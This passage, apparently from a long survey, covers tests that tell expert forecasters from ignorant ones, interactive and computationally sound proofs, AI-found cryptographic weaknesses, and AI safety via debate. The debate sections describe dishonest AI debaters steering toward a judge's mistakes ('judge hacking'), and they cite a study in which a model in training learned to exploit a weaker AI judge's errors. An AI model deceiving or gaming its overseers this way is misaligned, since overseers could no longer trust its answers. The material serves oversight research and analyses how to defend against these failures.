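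These extra predictions help only if the tester also gives up her deadline. With a deadline, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that someone who knows the true probabilities would pass, even if he has to submit a complete theory. Removing the deadline alone is not enough, because Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can still pass essentially any such test that uses only the actual forecasts and outcomes. With both changes, useful tests exist. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs one for which every strategy of generating theories at random risks rejection on some sequence of outcomes. But the tester may have to wait an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster.

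A test doesn't need the complete theory if forecasters are limited to what a computer can do. Hu and Shmaya construct a test that uses only actual forecasts and outcomes, and that no computer program can be sure of passing without knowledge, however long it runs. The test itself can run in polynomial time. To pass every computable test without knowledge, a forecaster would need to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops, and no program can do that. But their test also has no deadline. If the forecaster knows when the tester will stop, Sandroni's theorem still gives him a strategy that works until then, though it may be infeasible to compute.

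### Restricting the theories

A tester who already knows something about the process can refuse to consider theories that conflict with it. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example of what goes wrong without this restriction. The forecaster passes if the record was more probable under his theory than under a benchmark, such as a fair coin. He picks one of the 1,048,576 possible 20-day records at random, declares it impossible and makes all the others slightly more probable. He then passes unless the record he ruled out occurs, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

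Suppose instead that the tester accepts only theories with a fixed daily chance of rain. The forecaster must name that chance, and after 1,000 days the tester checks whether the share of rainy days is within 5 percentage points of it. An expert who knows the true chance almost always passes. An ignorant forecaster can spread his guesses evenly from 0 to 100 percent, but for some true values he will pass only about one time in ten.

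The restriction blocks Sandroni's proof because the forecaster may no longer be allowed to submit Nature's lottery as a theory. If Nature tosses a coin to choose between a 10 percent and a 90 percent daily chance of rain, the chance of rain on the first day is 50 percent. After one wet day, it rises to 82 percent, so no theory with a fixed chance describes the lottery. Pomatto proves that a class of theories is testable exactly when some lottery over its members produces a process sufficiently far from every member. In that case, the best tests compare the forecaster with an imaginary Bayesian who starts from a suitable prior over the class.

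*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gets a similar result for processes in which the order of outcomes does not affect their probability, and needs only next-day forecasts. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, find that falsifiability can separate experts from non-experts if the experts can acquire more information.

The restriction has to be true, or the tester will reject experts whose correct theories fall outside it. A very strong restriction can also make the expert unnecessary. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that if the tester knew the process was this simple, she could learn almost everything about it from the data. The expert's main advantage would then be knowing the answer before the data came in.

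### Testing one forecaster against another

A tester with two forecasters can compare them without restricting their theories. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, as Pomatto describes it, the tester assumes that at least one forecaster is informed and compares how probable each made the actual record. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80 percent each day, and one forecaster says 80 percent while the other says 50 percent. If it rains on 24 days out of 30, the first forecaster made that record about 325 times as probable as the second did (1.6²⁴ × 0.4⁶).

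Computing power does not help an ignorant forecaster much here. Let P(s) be the true probability of a record s, which the informed forecaster reports, and Q(s) the probability that the other one gives it. The average of Q(s)/P(s) under the true process is

Σ P(s) · Q(s)/P(s) = Σ Q(s) ≤ 1,

where the sums cover the records that can occur. The ignorant forecaster therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of making the record 100 times as probable as his informed rival does, even if he is computationally unbounded. The guarantee does not cover an honest expert who can only approximate the true probabilities. In the example with random primes, an expert who had not seen the primes would lose to an ignorant rival who could factor.

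The comparison also depends on one forecaster being informed. Foster and Vohra report that Olszewski and Sandroni showed that two uninformed forecasters can both pass a test meant to select one who knows the truth, even if they don't coordinate their forecasts.

Decision makers are harder to compare than forecasters, because nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a government that chooses a policy and an opposition that recommends one, when the public sees only the results of the government's choice. If one side has all the other's information and useful information of its own, a test that averages a score over many decisions can identify the better-informed side when both choose simultaneously. No such test works in general if one side chooses after seeing the other's choice. Even with simultaneous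 choices, a government that wants to pass the test may choose bad policies. When there are two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can also guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare, and a government could get that half by tossing a coin.

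## When a stronger prover can and cannot convince a verifier of a falsehood

A tester who has only a record of forecasts cannot ask follow-up questions. A receiver who hears a claim about a computation often can, and well-chosen questions can make the sender's extra computing power useless for deceiving her. Theorists study this in interactive proofs, where they call the sender the prover and the receiver the verifier. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. Fortnow and Vohra, whose hardest forecasting test uses the record of such a proof, require two properties:

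- Completeness: if the statement is true, a prover who follows the protocol convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince her, whatever he does, except with small probability.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

Suppose a merchant claims that two bottles hold different wines, but his customer can't taste a difference. The customer tosses a coin where he can't see it, uses the result to choose a bottle, pours him a glass, and asks which bottle it came from. If he can taste a difference, he always answers correctly. If the wines are identical, he is right half the time, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. More computing power would not help him, because the wine in the glass is the same whichever way the coin lands.

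If she poured from the bottles in a fixed order, he would only have to learn the order. Similarly, if a verifier's questions were fixed, the prover could write out all his answers in advance, and she would be reading an ordinary written proof, which can settle only questions in NP. Random questions let her check much more. Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, showed that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. A strong enough prover could convince her that a player can force a win at Hex, or that a network contains no group of 300 mutual friends, which nobody knows how to prove with a short written proof. This takes only one prover, whereas debate uses two who compete.

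### A false claim about a sum

The sum-check protocol of Lund and colleagues is the core of Shamir's result, and a small case shows how it works. Suppose a prosecutor says the defendant could have opened a safe with two locks. Let x be 1 if he had a master key that opens both locks, and 0 if not. Let y and z record in the same way whether he had the separate keys to the first and second lock. The judge wants to know how many of the eight combinations of x, y and z would have let him open the safe. The answer is 5: the four with the master key, and the one with both separate keys but no master key.

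The expression x + y − xy is 1 if at least one of x and y is 1, and 0 if both are 0. So

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(x + z − xz)

is 1 when he could have opened the safe and 0 otherwise, and the count is the sum of g over the eight combinations. The judge could work that out herself, but with 100 unknown facts there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and she would need help.

The protocol removes one variable at a time until only one value of g is left to check. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The count is at most 8, so this doesn't change it. Working modulo 101 also lets x, y and z take any value from 0 to 100, even though a value such as 10 doesn't describe anything about the keys.

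1. The prosecutor sends a polynomial in X, which he says is the sum of g(X, y, z) over the four combinations of y and z. The judge checks that its degree is at most two and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the total he claimed.
2. She draws a random number r₁ from 0 to 100 and substitutes it for X. He must now defend the resulting value as the sum of g(r₁, y, z).
3. They do the same for y, with a new random number r₂, and then for z, with r₃.
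4. She calculates g(r₁, r₂, r₃) herself and compares it with the last value he had to defend.

The true first polynomial is X² + 2X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4, which add up to 5. If the prosecutor falsely claims a count of 6, he has to send a different polynomial. The table shows an exchange in which he does this and the judge draws 10, 30 and 50.

| Round | True polynomial | Polynomial he sends | Number she draws | True value | Value he must defend |
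|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X² + 2X + 1 | 2X² + 33X + 36 | 10 | 20 | 61 |
| 2 | 2Y + 9 | 43Y + 9 | 30 | 69 | 87 |
| 3 | 17Z + 26 | 35Z + 26 | 50 | 68 | 59 |

Each false polynomial passes the check in its own round. For example, the first has the values 36 and 71, which add up to 107, or 6 modulo 101. But each one leaves the prover with another false value to defend. After the third round he is committed to 59, but the judge calculates that g(10, 30, 50) is 68, so she rejects his claim.

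He could have escaped detection if she had drawn X = 2 or X = 68, where his first polynomial agrees with the true one. He would then have had a true value to defend and could have answered honestly from then on. However clever he is, he can't arrange more than two such numbers in a round, because two different polynomials of degree at most two agree at no more than two points. His chance of escaping detection is at most 2/101 in each round and at most 6/101, or about 6 percent, over all three.

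For N variables, polynomials of degree at most d and arithmetic modulo a prime q, the same reasoning bounds the chance of accepting a false claim by Nd/q, which *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) describes as the usual bound. Replacing 101 with the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 cuts the chance in the example to about 3 in 10¹⁸. For 100 facts, the judge would need a prime larger than any possible count. With 2¹²⁷ − 1 and a degree of two, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁶.

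The judge doesn't need to know which numbers would let him escape detection. Fortnow and Vohra note that in Shamir's protocol, too, it can be hard to tell a bad random choice from a good one, but bad ones are so rare that she will almost certainly avoid them. Shamir's protocol uses products as well as sums to handle games such as Hex, with extra steps that keep the degrees low. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of soundness, and *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on it.

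The argument depends on when the prosecutor learns the random numbers. If he knew in advance that the first would be 10, he could send X² + 87X + 60. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, as he claimed, but its value at 10 is 20, the true value. He could then be honest for the rest of the exchange, and she would accept a false count. A judge who uses a pseudorandom generator is therefore not safe from an unbounded prover, who in a long protocol could work out the seed from her first few numbers and predict the rest. Real coins prevent this if she tosses them after he sends each polynomial.

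### What the guarantee leaves out

The protocol proves only a statement about g, so the judge still has to decide whether g describes the safe. If the "master key" opened only one of the locks, a correct proof that the count is 5 would mislead her. The prosecutor can also choose which true statements to prove, just as he chose which witnesses to report, so she does better to pick the question herself. If he fails to prove a statement, she can't conclude that it is false, because he may be unwilling to prove it or unable to do the computation.

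That computation can be enormous, because the honest prosecutor has to add up g over every combination of the other variables to find the first polynomial directly. With 100 facts, a machine that handled 10¹⁸ combinations a second would need about 20,000 years. An honest seller of CDOs faces the same obstacle if he wants to show that his pools contain no planted dense subgraph. An interactive proof of this exists, because a program could go through every possible set of lemon classes in a small amount of memory, but giving the proof would take the seller an equally infeasible amount of work. More computing power therefore helps a prover establish true claims but doesn't improve his chance of establishing false ones.

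A prover with enough computing power could even compute the receiver's Bayesian posterior for her. If a sender publishes the source code of his signalling rule, that posterior is one very large sum divided by another, which she cannot compute herself. He could compute both sums and use the sum-check protocol to prove to her that they are correct. She would only need to check the proof, and would not have to trust him.

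### Proofs that only a weak prover cannot fake

Other proof systems, called computationally sound, protect the verifier only if the prover's computing power is limited. Convincing proofs of false statements exist in these systems, and the verifier relies on the prover being unable to find one.

The idea goes back to commitment schemes. In the scheme that Halpern and colleagues define, each commitment permanently fixes one bit, and only the receiver's lack of computing power stops her from reading it. In *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) wanted a prover's secrets to stay hidden even from an unbounded verifier, which requires each commitment to be equally compatible with 0 and with 1. Such a commitment has one key that opens it as 0 and another that opens it as 1, so a prover who can find both can change his answer after hearing the question. No scheme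 of this kind can therefore protect both sides from unlimited computing power.

Kilian (1992) accepted the weaker guarantee in exchange for very short proofs. His method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Some files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests, and two such files are called a collision. The prover first writes his proof in a redundant format in which any attempt to prove a false statement leaves errors in many places. He hashes the proof and sends only the digest. The verifier then picks a few blocks of the proof at random, and he sends her those blocks with enough intermediate hashes to link them to the digest. This lets her be confident of the proof after reading only a small part of it. If the proof has about a million blocks and each hash is 256 bits long, linking each block to the digest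 takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A prover who could find collisions could prepare different versions of a passage with the same digest, then show the verifier whichever one holds up to her question. Among t files there are about t²/2 pairs, and two random k-bit digests match with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a collision becomes likely after he tries roughly 2^(k/2) files. For the same reason, a group of only 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday.

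Finding a collision in an 80-bit hash takes about 2⁴⁰ trials, or 18 minutes at a billion trials a second. A 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ trials, or 10²² years at the same speed. An unbounded prover can find a collision in either case.

Micali, in *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000), removes the conversation as well. The prover gets his "random" questions by hashing what he has already written, and publishes the whole exchange as a single file that anyone can check. But this lets him make as many attempts as he likes in private, like a sender who searches through many selections of facts and reports only the best. In a live sum-check modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, a 3 in 10¹⁸ chance of fooling the verifier is negligible. If the questions come from a hash, he can keep varying his false polynomial until the hash gives a number that lets it pass. Each hash succeeds with a probability of up to 2 in 2⁶¹, so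 a thousand machines, each computing a billion hashes a second, could expect to succeed in about two weeks. Designers of such proofs therefore have to use larger numbers.

Many current systems use both ideas. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) surveys SNARKs, short proofs in which the prover commits to some data and then proves that the data meet certain conditions. Thaler argues that the fastest designs use sum-check to reduce the prover's work, partly by exploiting repeated structure in the computation. Such a system may be vulnerable through its commitments or hashed questions even if it contains a protocol that no prover can cheat.

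Before relying on a check, a receiver should find out whether it is sound against every sender or only against those with limited computing power. Looking up every pair in a list of supposed mutual friends exposes any false list, no matter how powerful the sender is, but Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test exposes an ignorant forecaster only if he cannot factor. To use a test like theirs, the receiver also needs to estimate what the sender can compute, with a wide margin for error.

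### When the estimate turns out to be wrong

Faster hardware is an easier risk to plan for than a new algorithm, which can do much more damage. A machine a million times faster would still need 10¹⁶ years to find a collision in a 256-bit hash by trial and error. But in 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google found a collision in SHA-1, a 160-bit hash function, after about 2⁶³ hash computations. Trial and error would have taken about 2⁸⁰, some 100,000 times as many.

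AI systems now find such algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

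Someone who claims to have broken a cipher may also know more than the receiver, and some of these claims are much easier to check than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, points out that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack, which takes a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result speeds up an attack that remains infeasible, so nobody can test the result by running the attack. A machine-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

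An important theoretical advance may also leave practical security unchanged. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new post-quantum standards rest on problems of this type. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm's running time grows far more slowly than that of earlier attacks as one of the dimensions increases. At the sizes used in practice, however, it is much slower than those attacks, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis is a more extreme case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm behind it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with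 fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. A receiver who depends on a computationally sound proof should therefore ask how much computation an attack needs at the size she uses, as well as how that amount grows.

### The findings of December 2026

Nobody outside a small group can answer that question for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they are not mistakes in particular programs. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to make public and when. They also said that the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results, and that they are bringing forward their own systems' move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

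The companies withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms, give exact dates for the discoveries or state how much an attack would cost. Bloomingbit notes that the report that RSA-2048 survived comes from two unnamed people cited by the Financial Times, not from the companies.

In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Whitehouse confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, but he would not say which algorithms were affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

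Outsiders found it hard to infer more from the official warnings. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice results, but Whitehouse and then the companies ruled out that connection. The agency's advice to inventory public-key algorithms suggests that the problem lies in those algorithms and not in hash functions, though no public statement confirms this.

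If the companies have a practical attack, they could prove it without explaining how it works, by having a sceptic generate a fresh key and then forging a signature for it. But this would reveal which algorithm is weak, and they have chosen not to disclose that. If their method only cuts an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, the attack is still infeasible and they can't demonstrate it, so the public has to rely on the companies and on officials who learned the details in confidence.

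If a computationally sound proof relies on a scheme that the prover secretly knows how to break, the verifier may be unable to tell a false proof from a true one. A proof she accepted before anyone could fake it remains good evidence even if someone later finds an attack. But if a prover made a commitment before he learned of an attack and opens it afterwards, he may be able to open it to whichever value suits him.

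The verifier can rely less on any single assumption. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that a weak scheme is quick to replace. Combining also works for commitments that use hash functions. If the prover has to send two digests of his proof, made with two unrelated hash functions, he can change a passage later only by finding two versions that collide under both. An unbounded prover could still do that, so a verifier who may face one needs a protocol like sum-check, with coins that the prover cannot predict.

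## What debate assumes about a polynomial-time judge

The sum-check protocol protects a judge from a prover, however much it can compute, but only if she has a formula for what she wants to check. Nobody has a formula for whether a contract is fair or a research plan is safe, and often the only way to find out is to ask a person. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on such questions, even when those systems are far more capable than their supervisors. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner of this zero-sum game. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do.

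Suppose Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind after each statement, so the debate should stop only when neither debater can change it again, even if she feels sure earlier. Both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy, but they leave it to experiments to establish where that holds.

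### One path through the tree

In theory, a judge can settle enormous questions this way while checking very little. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and suppose Alice claims that

∃x ∀y ∃z [ (x = 1 or y = 1) and z = y ].

In words, there is an x such that, for every y, some z makes the condition in brackets true. Alice chooses x, then Bob chooses y, then Alice chooses z. The judge checks the condition once, for those three values, and Alice wins if it holds.

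The claim is true, and Alice can always win by choosing x = 1 and then copying Bob's y. If she chooses x = 0, Bob wins by choosing y = 0, so the result is reliable only when both sides play well. If Alice instead makes the stronger claim that one choice of x and z works for every y, she must choose z before Bob chooses y. This claim is false, and Bob wins by choosing the opposite of her z, although the judge's check is the same as in the first game.

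With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values, but the judge checks only one. Alice has a strategy that always wins if the claim is true, and Bob has one if it is false. Any question in PSPACE can take this form, with polynomially many variables and a condition that the judge can check in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues conclude that debate with optimal play answers every question in PSPACE. If Alice makes a single statement and Bob makes none, the game covers only questions in NP.

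Another example is a debate about how many primes there are below 1,024. Alice states the total and the number below 512, which also fixes the number in the upper half. Bob says which half she has miscounted, she splits that half in two, and they repeat this. After ten rounds they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The true total is 172. If Alice says 173, she must be wrong about at least one half in every round, so Bob can keep choosing a miscounted half until her false claim is about a single number. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate takes 1,000 rounds, while the best known algorithm would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

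In sum-check, the judge uses random numbers to catch a lie. In debate, Bob points out the lie, so the judge needs neither random numbers nor algebra. This matters when the final check is a human judgment, which the computation can consult only as a black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem that one prover can establish anything in PSPACE fails once the computation can consult a black box. Efficient checking is still possible if two provers compete.

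### Earlier games with two provers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics of debate to the alternating machines that Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described in 1981, long before debate was proposed. When an alternating machine branches, some steps succeed if at least one branch does, and others only if every branch does. Alice's turns correspond to the first type of step and Bob's to the second.

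Complexity theorists later studied refereed games, in which two provers with unlimited computing power argue opposite sides. *Short Quantum Games* describes the verifier as a referee who enforces the rules and announces the winner. If both provers see everything, such games cover PSPACE. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) credits Feige and Kilian with showing that if the referee can question each prover in private, the games cover exactly EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) also credits them with showing that games with only two turns cover PSPACE. But these two-turn games use algebra that does not work with a black box, so they are little help when the referee has to consult human judgment.

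### What soundness depends on

In the theorem, both debaters play perfectly and the judge never makes a mistake. For a real debate to be sound, four things must hold at least approximately:

- the judge answers the final small question correctly,
- the honest debater can find the refutation,
- the debaters are evenly matched,
- a debater cannot search for questions that the judge gets wrong.

The final question in a debate can be small but unfamiliar to the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to one inference that the judge can check by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues do not know whether people can do this reliably. People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they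 already believe, so a strong debater could build a case on a popular falsehood.

Using several judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of five such judges is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Voting doesn't correct a mistake they all share. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call exploiting such weaknesses "judge hacking" and cite a theoretical argument that diverse juries may reduce it.

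The honest debater may also be unable to find the winning move, since perfect play could require exploring every combination of the variables. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists.

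If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may get away with lies that a better opponent would refute. Using copies of the same model makes them equally capable, and holding each debate twice with the order reversed removes any advantage from speaking first. But equal ability is not enough if a lie takes less computation to construct than to expose. If Alice multiplies two large primes and lies about the factors, an equally capable Bob cannot factor the product. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes, where Bob might find the primes. They write that this would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

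### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A debater who knows of a single mistake the judge makes can use it to win with a false claim. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate decides by eye and is right about every number except 91 (7 × 13), which she thinks is prime. Alice claims 173 primes and always puts the extra one in the half that contains 91. Bob correctly identifies that half as the one with the error every time, so after ten rounds they reach 91 and the judge rules for Alice. Alice can win every debate this way, even though the judge is right about 99.9 percent of the numbers.

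Suppose the judge is wrong on one question in a thousand, independently, and a debater can choose among N final questions. The probability that she is wrong on at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is about 10 percent for N = 100, 63 percent for N = 1,000 and 99.995 percent for N = 10,000. If only half of her mistakes favour the liar, the probability of at least one that does is still 99.3 percent for N = 10,000. Making the judge ten times as accurate lowers the 99.995 percent to 63 percent, but a debater who searches ten times as many questions raises it back to 99.995 percent.

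A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's error only if he can recognise it and steer the debate towards it. This requires a good model of the judge, which training can give him because it reinforces whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that a model in training learned to exploit the systematic errors of a less capable AI judge. It learned to do so sooner when the judge was weaker, and debate slowed this down. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

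The judge's mistakes can also multiply during training. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters never see the correct answers, only the judge's verdicts. For any constant d above 1, there is a problem on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. Even a low rate of misjudged debates could therefore produce a model that is wrong much more often than its judge.

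### Letting Bob overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial defence, which assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Before they start, Bob marks at most a fraction ε of the questions, and he may change the judge's answer to any of them however he likes. If debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of changes.

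In the prime-counting debate, ε = 1 percent would let Bob rewrite the answers for 10 of the 1,024 numbers. If Alice tries to exploit the judge's mistake about 91, Bob marks 91 and corrects the answer. In general, if the judge's mistakes all fit within Bob's allowance, he can correct every one, so Alice cannot win with a false claim. But he can also rewrite correct answers, so an honest Alice can no longer prove claims that depend on every answer, such as that the total is exactly 172. She can still prove that the total is below 200, because ten changes could raise it only to 182.

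The allowance only has meaning for a given distribution of questions. Debaters may learn to ask the judge very different questions from the ones people normally ask. A judge who is wrong on 0.1 percent of ordinary questions could be wrong on every question she gets in a debate, if the debaters steer towards that 0.1 percent. Developers can measure which questions trained debaters raise, but they still have to assume that the judge gets enough of them right.

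In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how an experiment could verify ε when nobody knows the correct answers. He also worries that a small allowance could cover everything relevant to a narrow topic. If the debate is about whether one program ever stops, and the allowance is a fraction of all programs, Bob could rewrite every answer that bears on that program. Irving replies that larger teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. When they can't, he suggests that developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, though he admits this is not ideal.

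No debate rule can fix every error. Irving describes debate as a shortcut for a larger computation in which people would follow every branch of the argument. If human biases would make even that computation unsafe, reaching its result faster through debate does not help.

### Persuasion games and refereed games

The terms of the persuasion models translate fairly directly into those of debate.

| Persuasion | Debate |
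|---|---|
| Sender | Debater |
| Receiver | Judge |
| State of the world | Correct answer |
| Signal | Transcript of the debate |
| Signalling rule, to which the sender commits | Protocol, which the judge or the developer fixes |
| Receiver's action | Verdict |

Debate differs from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model in who sets the rules. Their prosecutor designs the investigation, so he can stop it at the result g, when half of the remaining defendants are innocent. He gets 60 convictions because the judge cannot ask for more information. In a debate, the judge's side sets the rules. Suppose she lets a defence lawyer who knows the truth respond to every g, and for each innocent defendant, some fact she can check proves his innocence. The lawyer points to that fact for each of the 30 innocent defendants, so convictions fall from 60 to 30, and the prosecutor does no better than with a perfect investigation.

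Debaters commit to nothing and see the question before they choose what to say, so the protocol has to work whatever strategies they use. The nearest equivalent to a sender's commitment is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player fixes a strategy and the other responds. Li and colleagues note that one later protocol is sound only in this sense, meaning that Bob has a winning response to each dishonest strategy Alice might fix, but may need a different response for each. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater has one strategy that beats every opponent.

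A Bayesian receiver is right on average over her prior, but she has to compute a posterior, which may take more computation than she can do. The debate theorem also differs in its guarantee, which needs no prior, applies to each question separately, and requires the judge only to carry out the final check. She does not have to discount the debaters' claims because of their motives. If the theorem's assumptions fail, a judge who trusts the verdicts may be misled, and one who suspects this has to discount true verdicts along with false ones.

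### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem allows the honest debater unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do without this assumption, but only for questions that a person could settle by following written instructions for T steps, some of which call for human judgment. They model this judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers small questions but should be consulted sparingly. In their protocols, the honest debater does roughly as much work as carrying out the instructions would take, and the judge does far less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

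In the simplest protocol, Alice writes down all T steps and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge checks that step, consulting the human-judgment oracle at most once. If Alice has done every step correctly, any step Bob chooses will pass. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step is also wrong, and Bob can find it by following the instructions himself. More computing power does not help a dishonest Alice, because it cannot make a wrong step correct. The protocol therefore removes the need for two of the assumptions, that the honest debater can find the refutation and that the debaters are evenly matched.

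Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems. The resource requirements below omit constant factors. S is the memory the instructions require, and l is the length of one question to the oracle.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers, one continuous debate | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed human answers, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
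| Random human answers, cross-examination | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |
| Alice proposes a solution, fixed answers | T | l log T | constant |
| Alice proposes a solution, random answers | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The continuous debate works by halving, like the debate about primes, so a million steps take about 20 rounds. Cross-examination means questioning copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, and letting the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. Both protocols for proposed solutions also use cross-examination.

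Human answers vary, so in the protocols for random answers, Alice gives probabilities. In an example from the paper, a researcher wants to combine studies of whether caffeine improves learning. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75 percent chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

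If a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes, she could also make each step plausible but the final result very improbable. To prevent this, Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Separate copies of Alice and Bob supply the numbers, so neither side can adjust its number to the other's. The result is therefore random if at least one side is honest.

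The quantity K measures how much small changes in the human answers can affect the final one. Suppose a plan passes only if a rater approves all 1,000 of its steps. If the rater approves each step with probability 99.95 percent, the plan passes 61 percent of the time. At 99.85 percent, it passes only 22 percent of the time. K is therefore more than 380 and K² more than 140,000, so debate would need more human judgments than checking every step once. Debate saves human judgments only when K is small compared with √T.

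Even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, however long the argument is. Much of this number comes from wide safety margins in the proof. The computer-checked version uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust. One debate guarantees only that Alice wins at least 60 percent of the time when she is right and at most 40 percent when she is wrong. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 2 percent, but takes 101 times as much work.

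To keep the honest debater efficient, the protocols require Alice to write out an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. The debate about primes with 1,000 binary digits does not meet this requirement, because a full count would take more steps than anyone could write down. Some conclusions that a powerful AI system reaches may also have no human-checkable argument of reasonable length. The protocols also require debaters to predict human judgments accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some questions.

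### Whether polynomial time describes a person

A polynomial-time judge can work longer on a longer question, but a human judge has limited time and attention. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of m logic gates can carry out the judge's procedure, she needs to read only about log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge compares that gate's output with its two inputs. The paper's main theorem implies that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can decide every problem in PSPACE.

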